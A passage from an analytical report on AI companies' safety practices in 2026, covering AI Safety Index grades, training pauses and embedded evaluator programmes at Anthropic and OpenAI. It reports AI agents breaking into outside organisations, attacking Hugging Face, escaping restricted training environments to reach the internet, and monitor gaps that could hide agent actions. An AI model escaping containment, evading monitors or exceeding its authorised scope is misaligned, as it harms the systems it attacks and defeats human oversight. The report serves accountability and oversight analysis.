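The *AI Safety Index* can be used to check these case studies because its measures stay mostly the same between editions. The winter edition, which Cumming (2025) introduced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, covered eight companies. The summer 2026 edition added the French company Mistral.

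| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (A+ is 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

The grades broadly fit the cases. Google's better reporting kept its grade level, and xAI fell despite having published a framework. But OpenAI's drop means very little, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. xAI's score fell by at least 0.35, because a D starts at 1.0. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth partly because three companies near it got worse.

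The index has other limits. The summer edition added two measures, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, so a company's grade can change even if its conduct doesn't. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and that Mistral told AFP the method did not suit developers who release their models openly. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven reviewers founded Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that a strong score for disclosure or governance doesn't show how a model will behave in use.

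The most serious gap is that the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, just over five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the grades don't reflect that attack or anything companies did in response.

### Pauses after the 2026 break-ins

After the summer's incidents, the companies took steps their critics had wanted for years. Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

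| Step | Company | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in some reinforcement learning, announced in August | OpenAI | Carried out for two weeks; the largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| Pause in training and other work with its most capable models, September | OpenAI | Carried out for 11 days |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from release in October | OpenAI | Shelved, and no later release appears to be public |
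| Safety cases for training new models | OpenAI | Proposed; unclear whether it has completed one |
| Halt to outside hacking tests, and a pause in riskier training environments | Anthropic | The pause in training environments lasted several weeks; unclear when the tests resumed |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | Began in October |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | OpenAI | Began in November, with narrower access |

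In early July, before the attack, OpenAI resumed its evaluations three days after agents crashed an internal server. Not For Private Gain considers the speed of that restart one of the safety decisions covered by OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. In August, by contrast, OpenAI stopped some training and moved resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

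The August measures did not prevent another containment failure. In September, within weeks of OpenAI restarting its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI responded more thoroughly this time. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it moved training into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October.

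OpenAI then said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while evading its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That wording does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice. There was also little outside confirmation. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

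OpenAI also announced the restart 22 days after it happened. It had promised to resume only when it was confident in its safeguards, and during those three weeks outsiders could not question whether that confidence was justified.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a release is a more striking change. In 2024, it had invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before testing began. In September 2026, it shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. Safety frameworks are supposed to make test results delay products in this way. But one decision doesn't establish a process, particularly as OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before while admitting that it was harder to monitor.

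Anthropic described its own pauses on 31 August, a month after it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. It was pausing some of its work alone, although six months earlier it had dropped its promise to do so. Stopping a faulty set of tests for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a new model while competitors carry on, so the episode is little evidence of whether Anthropic would halt a model.

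### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Because outsiders were watching both promises from the start, the promises are a good test of whether the companies now keep their word.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories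 of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

Only METR has access at this level. Other evaluators get less, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic had first named Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business group, and it pays Accenture directly for the work. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That objection applies less to METR, but its team is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners,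 and that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.
- Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
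- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own checks may have missed.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's assessors do not have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

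OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The lack of standards is a reasonable excuse for starting small, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had a month before. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance against the company, but the terms OpenAI offered support his criticism.

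The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomed the programme and thought the four were good choices. The terms for publication are better than those for access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal.

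By early December, Anthropic had kept the promise on a small scale and OpenAI had kept part of it. No findings from either programme appear to be public yet.

### What pushed the companies to change

The incidents are the clearest cause of the 2026 pauses. OpenAI stopped training within days of its September incident and cited the incident as the reason. Legislators and attorneys general were also asking questions by then, which may have made the pauses longer or more public, but a company whose agents are breaking into other people's systems has reason to stop them even without outside pressure.

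The companies' decisions on evaluators are harder to explain because several pressures arrived together. Amodei made his promise days after Jacob Coxon resigned, and Altman matched it almost at once, so pressure from staff and competition probably both played a part. OpenAI wrote only that the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, so ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes too far in saying OpenAI admits that political pressure forced it to act.

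California's lawsuit did not trigger OpenAI's contracts with its assessors. Bonta filed it on the day OpenAI named them, but Transluce had published its agreement three days earlier. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. However, Bonta's investigation was already under way in September, so legal pressure could still have influenced the terms or timing.

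Governments got the quickest results when they intervened before a release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it. OpenAI changed its plans without anyone having to show that it had broken a promise. It released the model to the public on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.
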